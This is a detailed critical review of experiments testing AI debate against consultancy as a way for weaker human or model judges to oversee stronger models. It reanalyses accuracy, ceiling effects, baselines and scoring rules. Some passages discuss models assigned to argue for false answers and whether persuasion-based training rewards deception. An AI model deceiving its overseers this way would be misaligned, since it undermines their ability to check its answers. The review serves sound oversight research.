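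Another concern is how much Khan and colleagues tuned their set-up before the main test. They ran seven smaller experiments, with 2,362 judgments in total, and between rounds they changed the debater model, the prompts, the length of the arguments and the way the software selected them. They wrote that the eighth experiment, the main test, aimed to "get statistically significant results across all protocols" with their most optimised models. Researchers who adjust a set-up until it looks promising can end up with one that favours their hypothesis.

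Several features of the study make this less worrying. The 47 test questions were new to the judges, so nobody could have tuned the debaters to people's verdicts on them. The researchers chose prompts by how often debaters won and deliberately avoided choosing them by judge accuracy. They also improved the consultants, introducing a new consultant prompt in the seventh round and, in the main test, selecting from 16 drafts for consultants as well as debaters.

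Debate did better than consultancy in all six preliminary rounds that compared them and in the main test, which is the best answer to the concern. The remaining preliminary round tested only debates. If the two protocols were equally good, debate would win all seven comparisons about once in 128 tries. The judges were the same people throughout, but each round used new questions, so the pattern doesn't depend on any assumption about *r*. Accuracy in static debate also stayed between 86% and 92% despite all the changes.

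The seven wins are not equally strong evidence, though. Until the sixth round, consultants did not get twice a debater's word allowance, so judges in debates had more text to read. Khan and colleagues introduced the larger allowance to rule out longer transcripts as the reason debate was winning. Three of the seven comparisons include this control, and three wins in a row would happen by chance one time in eight. The early rounds still make it unlikely that the main result was a fluke, but they are less useful for telling whether the arguments or the extra text produced the advantage.

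In the first round, GPT-4 debated without any selection of arguments and debate was already ahead, so more persuasive debaters can't fully explain why Khan and colleagues found a benefit and Michael and colleagues didn't. The GPT-4 part of the earlier study by Michael and colleagues was small enough to have missed a gain of almost 10 points, and the two studies also used different debater prompts and judge training. Debater skill does matter when the debaters are weaker models. When Khan and colleagues used Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as debaters in a final experiment with 519 judgments, accuracy in debate was lower than in any of the rounds with GPT-4 models.

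### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which most people already have an opinion, whereas people who judge a hidden story start with none. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether factual claims were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a set that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each session, a judge gave a verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single consultant over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict. The researchers kept 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

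| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap in final accuracy | Gap in improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points | 2.0 points |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise the gap in final accuracy, which is significant overall (*p* < 0.01). It would remain significant even with substantial clustering, since the variance would have to grow more than two and a half times to push *p* above 0.05. But judges in the debate sessions were already 1.8 points more accurate before they read anything, which leaves 8.3 points of the gap for the debates themselves.

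The people who judged consultancies may also have differed from those who judged debates. Judges completed 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates on average, which implies that about 68 people judged the 448 consultancies and about 51 judged the 448 debates. The similar starting accuracies are reassuring, but it would have been better for every judge to do both.

Much of debate's advantage over consultancy arises because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points. Consultants assigned the wrong answer talked many of these judges out of a correct verdict. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debate sessions is a better measure of how much debate adds to what people can do unaided. Based on the rounded percentages, judges changed their answer in about 117 of the 448 debate sessions, and changes towards the truth outnumbered changes away from it by 31. Ignoring clustering, this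 gives *p* = 0.004.

One *p*-value in the paper looks wrong. A caption gives *p* < 0.01 for the overall 1.3-point fall in accuracy under consultancy. The paper reports that 85 judgments went from right to wrong and 79 from wrong to right, and a paired test on those counts gives *p* of about 0.64. The caption's value is either a mistake or refers to a different comparison.

The evidence that debate helps sceptics more than consultancy does is weak. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this gap is not significant (*p* = 0.2), and more than half of it existed before the sessions started. Debate raised their accuracy by 7 points and consultancy raised it by 5. The data also do not show that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics. Rahman and colleagues fitted a model to test whether the advantage of debate depends on a judge's beliefs, and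 the effect was not significant (*p* = 0.13). Their models include a term for each participant but none for each claim, although each claim was used in about four sessions of each kind.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added claims about climate change and reported an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 gap was 10 points, so the climate gap was presumably close to 4.

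### Judges who know little about the subject

Carro and colleagues also asked judges for a verdict before and after the debate, but on developments that few people know much about. In one pair of competing claims, the supercomputer Frontier became either the first public exascale machine or the first public petascale machine in 2022. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and randomly removing some others to balance the groups.

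The main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with *p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests. Among the 80 people who judged a consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but consultancy raised their average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did.

The debate group's starting accuracy was 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A group with more wrong answers than right ones will tend to improve when people change their minds, even if they do so at random. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. If these 23 switches had occurred at the same rate among both sets of people, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points instead of 16. The low start therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain. In consultancy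 the two rates were almost equal, at 16 of 39 and 18 of 41, so the consultant changed many people's minds without making them more accurate overall.

The study contains two more tests of debate that are easy to overlook. In two other conditions, people each judged a debate alone, exactly as the first 92 did, and then discussed the question either with each other or with two language models.

| Condition | People | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
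|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

*"After" means after the debate or consultancy and before any discussion. The counts of people who switched are inferred from the published percentages.*

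The headline gain of 16 points is the largest among the three groups. The other two gains were 11 and 4 points, and neither was significant after correction. The combined gain of about 10 points is a better summary of the result than the 16. It starts from an accuracy close to 50%, which nearly removes the problem of the low start, and the evidence for it is much stronger, with *p* of about 0.0003 before any correction.

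It is less clear whether debate beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of this for individual human judges. One change was significant and the other was not, but that doesn't show that the two changes differ. In the combined data, accuracy changed by 12.7 points more with debate than with consultancy, but the 95% interval is wide, from about −3 to 28 points, mainly because so few people judged consultancies. The researchers calculated power in advance and concluded that they needed at least 200 participants, but that calculation was for a medium-sized interaction across all ten cells of the design, not the comparison between debate and consultancy.

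Carro and colleagues have little support for their claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about another claim on the same general topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it. The 58.4% is not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues rely instead on its similarity to the 57.6% accuracy of people who answered about the claim they had seen debated. The confidence interval for the difference between the two accuracies runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so accuracy on the related question could have been 13 points lower than on the debated one, which would mean that nothing transferred. Showing that the two accuracies are within 5 points of each other would take about 1,700 people in each group.

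The researchers also tested whether several judges do better than one. Discussion after the debate did not help, as accuracy among people who talked to each other went from 63.0% to 62.2%. To test voting, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had seen the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it (*p* = 0.028), or 65.3% after it when votes were weighted by confidence. The researchers assembled these groups afterwards from the participants in the table, so the gain comes from counting the same judgments differently and does not separately confirm that debate works.

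### Non-programmers judging code

In all these studies the judges could follow the arguments, even when they lacked the facts. A group at New York University wanted a larger gap between judges and debaters, so it asked people who had never programmed to judge questions about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots. Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They could question the models and use a search engine. Success would be some evidence that people can supervise systems whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce.

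The five judges had all judged debates for Khan and colleagues before. Each pilot had four questions, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, with easy questions and GPT-4-Turbo, judges were right in 8 debates and all 10 consultancies, and both mistakes were on the same question. In the second, with harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, they were right in 8 debates and 9 consultancies. The combined totals were 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (*p* = 0.34), and that figure does not account for the comparison resting on only five people and eight questions.

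The transcripts are more informative than the totals, and they show that the models were poor liars. One consultant had to argue that the text "Hello world" contains a sentence starting with "I", and appealed to the function's abstract and metaphorical logic. Another stated that 14 is less than 5. A debater in the first pilot called its own answer implausible. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the prompt suggested misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. It lied more readily on harder questions, but the debater with the correct answer also made mistakes on those. Judges rarely used the search engine, and some of those who did searched only for a variable name.

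The group abandoned the project in this form but argued in its write-up that the result doesn't count against debate. The aim was to imitate an expert who can deceive a layperson, and the setup didn't achieve this, since judges were right in 95% of consultancies. This is a fair reading of the transcripts, but setting tasks aside for this reason would be risky as a general rule, because the benefit of debate is measured by comparing its accuracy with that of consultancy. If researchers set aside every task on which consultancy does well, the remaining studies will make debate look more useful than it is. Publishing the pilots, as this group did, lets readers take them into account.

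## When accuracy is close to its upper limit

In the code pilots, judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies, so debate could have raised their accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. This is an example of a ceiling effect, in which scores are so close to their upper limit that differences between conditions shrink and a study can miss a real improvement.

The highest attainable score is usually below 100%, because most test sets contain some questions with a wrong or debatable answer key. If the key is wrong, a judge who finds the true answer loses the mark. If two answers are equally good, the best judge can only guess which one the question writer had in mind. Suppose the key is wrong for a share *w* of the questions, a share *a* are toss-ups, and the judge has a probability *q* of finding the better answer wherever there is one. Then

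measured accuracy = (1 − *w* − *a*) × *q* + *w* × (1 − *q*) + *a*/2

With *w* at 3% and *a* at 10%, a perfect judge scores 92%, and a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8.4, which is a modest loss. The limit is a bigger problem when one protocol already scores 88%, because no other can then score more than 4 points higher. Detecting a gain from 88% to 92% with 80% power takes about 880 independent judgments per condition.

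### Wrong and ambiguous answers in QuALITY

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) set the answer key of *QuALITY* by majority vote, combining the answers of three to five untimed readers with the question writer's own. They kept a question if more than half of the votes went to one answer and most readers called the question answerable and unambiguous. About 88% of the questions passed. The vote differed from the writer's answer on about 4% of the questions collected.

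Some errors survived in QuALITY. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for long texts, reused 202 QuALITY questions about 20 of the Gutenberg stories and corrected or deleted those with annotation errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how mistakes in one test pass unchanged into later tests built from it, because people treat the original answers as settled. Debate experiments that use QuALITY can inherit its mistakes in the same way.

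The debate papers use the hard half of QuALITY, which probably has more bad questions than the easy half. A question counts as hard if most readers given 45 seconds got it wrong, which can happen because the answer key is wrong. Individual readers called hard questions answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for easy ones.

To counter this, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader got right. Khan and colleagues did the same and also required the writer's answer to match the key. These filters raise the upper limit but can't remove every bad question. If two answers are equally defensible and readers pick between them at random, three readers will still all agree one time in four, and five readers one time in sixteen.

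### Estimates of the limit

Khan and colleagues cite 89% accuracy for people with access to the text, a figure that comes from a check on 20 passages. Pang and colleagues gave each question to three new readers and took their majority answer, which matched the answer key on 97.0% of easy questions and 89.1% of hard ones. The published percentages imply that only about 160 of the questions were hard, so the 95% confidence interval for the 89.1% figure runs from about 84% to 94%.

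The 89% figure is a poor match for the debate experiments. It is probably too low because the readers chose among four answers instead of two, and their questions had not passed the stricter filter. But a majority of three readers is more reliable than one, which makes the figure too high for comparison with a single judge. Of these differences, Khan and colleagues mention only the filter, and they call 89% a lower bound.

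Michael and colleagues estimated the limit by asking debaters, after each debate, whether the answer marked correct was in fact correct. The debaters called it a toss-up 10% of the time and thought it more likely wrong than right 3% of the time. The researchers counted each toss-up as half a correct answer and put the limit at about 92.5%. They add that the true limit may be higher, because people can often guess which answer the question writer intended even when they disagree with it. The judges were instructed to guess the intended answer.

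Their error analysis also suggests a higher limit. The researchers blamed a bad question for 3 of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates (13%). At most three more involved slight differences in meaning or an answer that the text only implied. Those 3 to 6 verdicts out of 154 would put the limit at 96% to 98%.

Khan and colleagues also report 92.5%, for a model judge with the full story, but the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. Their figure reflects the model's reading mistakes as well as errors in the answer key. With 47 questions, its 95% interval runs from about 81% to 97%. It is still the right kind of figure for judging how much debate helps that model, because it measures how well the same judge does with the text. Kenton and colleagues measured this too, and on tasks where the text is hidden from the judge during debate, all four of their judge models did best when they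 read the article themselves.

### How much of the gap debate recovers

Debate recovered 62% of the gap for Khan and colleagues' model judges on the 47 questions in the main test. It recovered about 60% on a separate set of 400 questions, so the result doesn't depend on those 47.

For human judges, the calculation needs a number that nobody measured in that study. Accuracy was 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided, but no one read the stories and answered the same questions. The result depends on what one assumes such readers would have scored:

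| Assumed limit | Where it comes from | Gap recovered by debate | Gap recovered by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | Readers in Pang and colleagues | 97% | 62% |
| 92.5% | Debaters' ratings in Michael and colleagues | 86% | 55% |
| 95% | Pooled verdicts, low end | 80% | 51% |
| 98% | Pooled verdicts, high end | 74% | 47% |

Debate is almost as good as reading the story if the upper limit is 89%, but if the limit is 98%, it falls short by a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the limit. The uncertain baseline adds to the problem. With a limit of 95%, debate recovers 84% of the gap if the baseline is 50% and 72% if the baseline is 70%.

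Khan and colleagues' data show that the upper limit on accuracy is above 89%. Their judges' pooled verdicts on debates were right 95% to 98% of the time. If the answer key capped scores at 89%, judges would miss at least about five of the 47 questions, but the best pooled result missed only about one. The main test used these same questions, so this comparison doesn't require generalising from a sample.

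Poor quotations contributed to two-thirds of the judges' wrong verdicts in debates. If better quotations had corrected all of those verdicts, accuracy would have been about 96%.

Pooled verdicts show the highest accuracy the answer key allows, but one person who reads a story once may still make mistakes, so the right limit for a single judge could be lower. Measuring that limit with three readers for each of the 47 stories would take at most about 140 hours, since Pang and colleagues' readers needed 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer 20 questions about it. By comparison, Khan and colleagues' annotators spent more than a thousand hours on judging.

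### Comparisons that the limit can hide

The study found static and interactive debate equally accurate, at 88% each, but differences are hardest to detect when accuracy is near its upper limit. If that limit is about 96%, accuracy could rise by at most 8 points, and letting judges ask questions might plausibly add 3. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,600 judgments per protocol, and the study had about 238.

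Accuracy had more room to improve in consultancy. Judging by the two published *p*-values, human judges there were probably about 5 points more accurate when they asked the questions than in the static version, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. But the ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because model judges were far below their limit and interaction still lowered their accuracy in debates on the set of 400 questions. Khan and colleagues' conclusion may well be right, but the human data support it only weakly.

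Accuracy near its upper limit also makes strong debaters hard to compare. Human accuracy stayed stable across Khan and colleagues' preliminary rounds, which is reassuring about the set-up. But because scores were already between 86% and 92%, the human data can't show whether making a strong debater more persuasive helps judges.

The evidence that debater skill matters to human judges comes mainly from their lower accuracy with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues used model judges to give debaters Elo ratings, which calculate strength from wins and losses. GPT-4-Turbo scored 141, Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 scored −60. Human judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, despite the 139-point difference in rating. So human accuracy seems to be higher with the GPT-4 models than with the weaker two, but it doesn't clearly rise with rating within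 either group. Khan and colleagues suggest that different arguments persuade people and models.

The claim that debate improves as debaters get stronger rests mostly on model judges, whose accuracy had room to rise. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend than Khan and colleagues, especially on tasks without a hidden text, where both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. They suggest that the judge depends less on the debaters when it can see everything they see. If a judge can already answer most of the questions alone, its accuracy will stay flat even if the arguments improve.

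### One gain on several scales

The same improvement produces a smaller gain in percentage points near the upper limit than elsewhere. Two common alternative measures are the share of errors removed and the odds ratio. Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, so debate removed 10/22, or about 45%, of the errors. The odds ratio compares the number of right verdicts per wrong one, which was 88/12 for debate and 78/22 for consultancy, giving a ratio of about 2.1.

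| Comparison | Accuracy | Gain in points | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges, consultancy and debate | 78% → 88% | 10 | 45% | 2.1 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges, consultancy and debate | 54% → 75.6% | 21.6 | 47% | 2.6 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, consultancy and debate | 74% → 84% | 10 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2, before and after debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 5.6 | 37% | 1.7 |
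| Carro and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, before and after debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 3.0 | 43% | 1.8 |

Debate raised the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' model judges by twice as many percentage points as that of their human judges, but it removed about the same share of each group's errors. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who claims that one kind of judge benefits more should say which scale they are using. The share of errors removed is probably the most useful measure when a model is trained on the verdicts, because each wrong verdict rewards a wrong answer.

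The last two rows show how the limit affects significance. Carro and colleagues report a significant gain for GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.044) and a non-significant one for Gemini 3 Flash (*p* = 0.16), although debate removed a larger share of Gemini's errors. The percentages imply that GPT-5.2 went from 30 errors to 19 and Gemini from 14 to 8, out of 198 judgments each. Gemini started with too few errors for even a large proportional reduction to reach significance.

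These scales still require knowing the upper limit. If 4% of the questions have a faulty answer key, human judges' avoidable errors in Khan and colleagues' experiment fell from 18% to 8%. That is a reduction of 56%, compared with 45% when all errors are counted.

### Making room for differences

The obvious remedy is to use harder questions. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either saturated, meaning models already scored near the top, or noisily labelled. They chose the hardest tasks they could find whose answers a program can check. One of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the visual logic puzzles on its own. Hard questions become easier as models improve, though. Several of the judge models in Carro and colleagues' experiment already scored 85% or more before reading a debate.

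Harder questions also tend to have less reliable answer keys, so researchers need to check them. Debate transcripts can help. On another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues' transcripts revealed tests that didn't match the written task, and the researchers used the transcripts to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

A more systematic method is to review a random sample of questions by hand. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of what language models know about UK public health guidance, did this for 800 questions and estimated that 5.5% of the full set were ambiguous or invalid. Most of those had two equally good answers, so a model that guessed between them would be marked correct about half the time, and the expected upper limit on accuracy was about 97%. A debate experiment with 47 questions could check all of them.

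Another remedy is to use the judges' confidence. A judge who moves from 60% to 90% confidence in the right answer has learned something, but their accuracy stays the same. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. By implication, only about 77% of the less confident verdicts were right. Debate was also more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold, which is stronger evidence than a single comparison of averages, although the comparisons reuse the same verdicts.

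A *proper scoring rule* turns confidence into a score that rewards honesty. Michael and colleagues' logarithmic score is an example. If a judge privately believes that an answer has probability *q* of being correct and reports *p*, the expected score is

*q* × log₂(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

The expected base-2 logarithmic score is highest when the reported probability equals the true probability, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected score. Raising the probability reported for a correct answer from 80% to 95% improves the score from −0.32 to −0.07, while accuracy stays the same. Khan and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared distance between the reported probability and the truth, and it was also better in debate than in consultancy.

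Scoring rules still depend on the answer key. If a judge assigns 95% probability to the true answer on every question, but the key is wrong for 3% of the questions, those 3% would account for almost two-thirds of the judge's total logarithmic penalty.

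## How the comparison condition and the task set the size of the gain

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 percentage points over the unaided baseline but only 10 over consultancy. For model judges, the gains were about 28 and 22 points. Changing the comparison from no help to consultancy therefore removes nearly two-thirds of the human gain but only about a fifth of the model gain. The reductions differ because model judges scored 54% with a lone consultant, barely better than guessing, while people scored 78%.

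Neither an unaided judge nor consultancy is a neutral comparison for debate. The unaided judge has seen none of the story, so almost any relevant text should help. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. They argue that consultancy doesn't solve it, because beating consultancy shows little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one, which is wrong half the time.

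### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Because the experimenters assign the right and wrong answers equally often,

accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (accuracy with truthful consultants + accuracy with lying consultants)

Debate has a built-in advantage over consultancy because every debate includes a case for the right answer, and half of all consultancies don't. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%.

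The human debates run by Michael and colleagues show how much depends on this 50% rate. Lying consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, so accuracy with them was 60%. The overall accuracy of 74% then implies about 88% with truthful consultants. If consultants told the truth in a share *h* of sessions, and judges reacted to them in the same way,

accuracy = 0.88*h* + 0.60(1 − *h*)

If the consultant were an expert who gave the right answer about 86% of the time (the value of *h*), accuracy with the consultant would match the 84% reached with debate, and the 10-point gain would disappear.

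Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They use it anyway because, like Michael and colleagues, they want to simulate the worst case of training on human approval.

There is a good argument for this choice. Suppose training rewards a consultant whenever the judge accepts its answer. Across all questions, the truth then wins more often than a lie by

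2 × accuracy − 1

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, this advantage was 56 points with human judges and 8 points with model judges. The same formula gives 76 and 51 points for debate. Consultancy with assigned answers is therefore a sensible way to measure how strongly the judges' verdicts would push a model towards honesty, but a poor way to estimate how accurate people would be with an ordinary AI assistant, which isn't wrong half the time.

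Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a more general measure of the same incentive, the agent score difference:

log(*p*₁) − log(*p*₀)

The measure is the difference between the natural logarithms of *p*₁ and *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*₀ is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an AI has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A test of a variant of the measure used 100 grade-school maths problems and a single judge model. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than the judge working without help. The test is small, but it supports the suspicion that consultancy is an unusually easy baseline to beat.

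### Letting the consultant choose

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that picks its own side and is rewarded during training for convincing the judge. If the truth is usually easier to defend, even a deceptive model would learn to argue for it. After training, the user would accept the consultant's answer.

Roger also describes cases where letting the consultant choose which answer to defend would beat debate. Suppose an argument's persuasiveness to the judge varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1, and arguments for the right answer are on average 0.1 more persuasive. In a debate, the right side would win only about 53% of the time, because the chance variation is much larger than this advantage. A consultant who knows the averages but can't predict the chance variation would always do best by choosing the right answer.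 The example assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how persuasive either one is.

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 debate paper, rejected that assumption in a reply. Khan could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and much of the benefit comes from that comparison. If the wrong answer to a question is easier to defend, an open consultant will defend it every time, while an assigned consultant will defend it only half the time.

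Open consultancy can also score well without any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge always believes the answer the model picks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side more than 90% of the time on a sample of their maths problems, so this protocol would beat most debates. A researcher who had worked on the debate and consultancy experiments made a similar point in a reply to Roger. If a model is already 90% accurate, deferring to it gives 90% accuracy, which leaves little room to measure what supervision adds. Starting every protocol at 50% makes the added information easier to measure.

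Assigned consultancy is the better comparison for testing whether an opponent makes lying harder, while open consultancy is more relevant to deciding whether to run debates instead of asking one model. In a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Roger said the direct way to address the dispute would be to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it learns to defend answers it believes are wrong. Prompting existing models can't test this because they already tend to be honest.

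### Tasks where the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test of how the task affects the gain. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only the last could judge questions with images.

| Type of task | Question sets | Debate compared with the unaided judge |
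|---|---|---|
| Judge can't see the source text | QuALITY stories; BoolQ (Wikipedia articles); GPQA (graduate-level science) with an expert's explanation for the debaters only | Better for three judges; no better for Gemma 7B |
| Judge sees everything, text only | MMLU (exam questions); GSM8KQA (school maths); PrOntoQA (logic); TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); GPQA | Better for GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037); no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (*p* = 0.1); worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
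| Judge sees everything, with images | MMMU (college-level questions) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. If the two were equally good, nine wins out of nine would happen about once in 512 tries, so the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. The paper is inconsistent about the strength of the evidence on the image task. The main text says consultancy was significantly worse there, but an appendix lists that task as the exception.

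The comparison with the unaided judge is much less favourable. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges on the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, because Gemma 7B is probably too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that the benefit there is small or absent. The one significant gain (*p* = 0.037) may not remain significant after a *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. If 0.037 is uncorrected, it becomes 0.15 with all four judges counted and 0.07 with only the two informative ones.

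A single task with 128 questions can't reliably show a gain of 5 points. If a judge is 75% accurate, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/128), or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 7.5 points either way. For the difference between two protocols, the interval extends about 10.6 points either way if the scores are independent. Both protocols use the same questions, which should narrow the interval, to about 7.5 points if the correlation between their scores is 0.5. Kenton and colleagues also judged most questions twice, with the answers in both orders, and averaged the results, which narrows it a little more.

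Pooling the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden gives 640 questions, which narrows the interval for a difference to about 5 points either way, again assuming independence. The non-significant result for Gemini 1.0 Pro therefore rules out a large benefit but not one of a few points. The pooled interval also applies only to these five tasks. If debate helps with some kinds of reasoning and hurts with others, five tasks are a small sample for predicting its effect on another.

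Kenton and colleagues then changed the comparison to open consultancy without running new debates. They kept only the consultancies in which the consultant happened to argue for the answer it would have given anyway. The consultant was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions. With this comparison, judges no longer did better with debate. They were more accurate with open consultancy on the hidden-text tasks. On the others, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues had corrected these results after questions from Roger prompted them to check their code. They found that they had used the judge's preferred answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which consultancies to keep.

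Kenton and colleagues consider the main advantage of debate to be that it helps judges reject wrong answers, which overall accuracy doesn't show. In open consultancy, judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more right ones. For training, catching errors probably matters more than the average score. But the consultant was wrong on only about 46 of the 384 hidden-text questions, so an accuracy of 50% on those cases would have a 95% interval of about 14 percentage points either way.

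Khan and colleagues had already found that debate helped little without a hidden text, but this result is in an appendix and gets far less attention than the QuALITY scores. When GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten benchmarks, debate beat the best direct prompting method on only one, TruthfulQA. That comparison is a little harsh on debate, because they took the best score from up to four prompting methods, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. They also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters, and found no improvement on tasks such as MMLU.

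Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY as a test of debate partly because the judge has to rely on the debaters. This is a sensible reason to develop debate methods on it. But the best-known gains therefore come from a task that the researchers preferred after debate had failed on others, and one shouldn't expect gains of that size elsewhere.

### Debate against open consultancy on code and logic

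Elasky and colleagues combined the two harder tests by hiding nothing from the judge and comparing debate with open consultancy. A proposer wrote and defended a solution, and in debates a critic could agree or disagree. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, by contrast, one debater always had to oppose the other, even when the other was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each of the five pairings matched a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same developer.

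They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. For each class,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in that class, *FP* the number it wrongly puts there and *FN* the number it misses. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has a macro-F1 of only about 0.42. A judge who approves 56 of the correct ones and rejects 18 of the 26 wrong ones is no more accurate, at 74%, but has a macro-F1 of 0.70. The second judge is far more useful for training, because it withholds reward from most bad answers.

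Reporting macro-F1 is reasonable, but it makes the gains hard to compare with those in other papers. A 14-point gain in macro-F1 can correspond to a much smaller gain in accuracy. In a side experiment, for example, adding a second consultant lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for one pairing but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (95% interval) | *p* | Holm threshold |
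|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | < 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | < 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 0.23 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 0.93 | 0.050 |

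*Gains are in points, with macro-F1 multiplied by 100.*

The intervals and *p*-values come from a paired bootstrap over the problems. The last column applies the Holm correction, a less strict alternative to Bonferroni. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the three gains are significant after the correction.

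Elasky and colleagues made about 30 such comparisons and corrected only within groups of related ones. Multiplying each *p*-value by 30 to correct for all of them would raise the one for the Opus pairing to 0.09, while the other two gains would still be significant. Treating the five main comparisons as a group is defensible, since they address the paper's central question.

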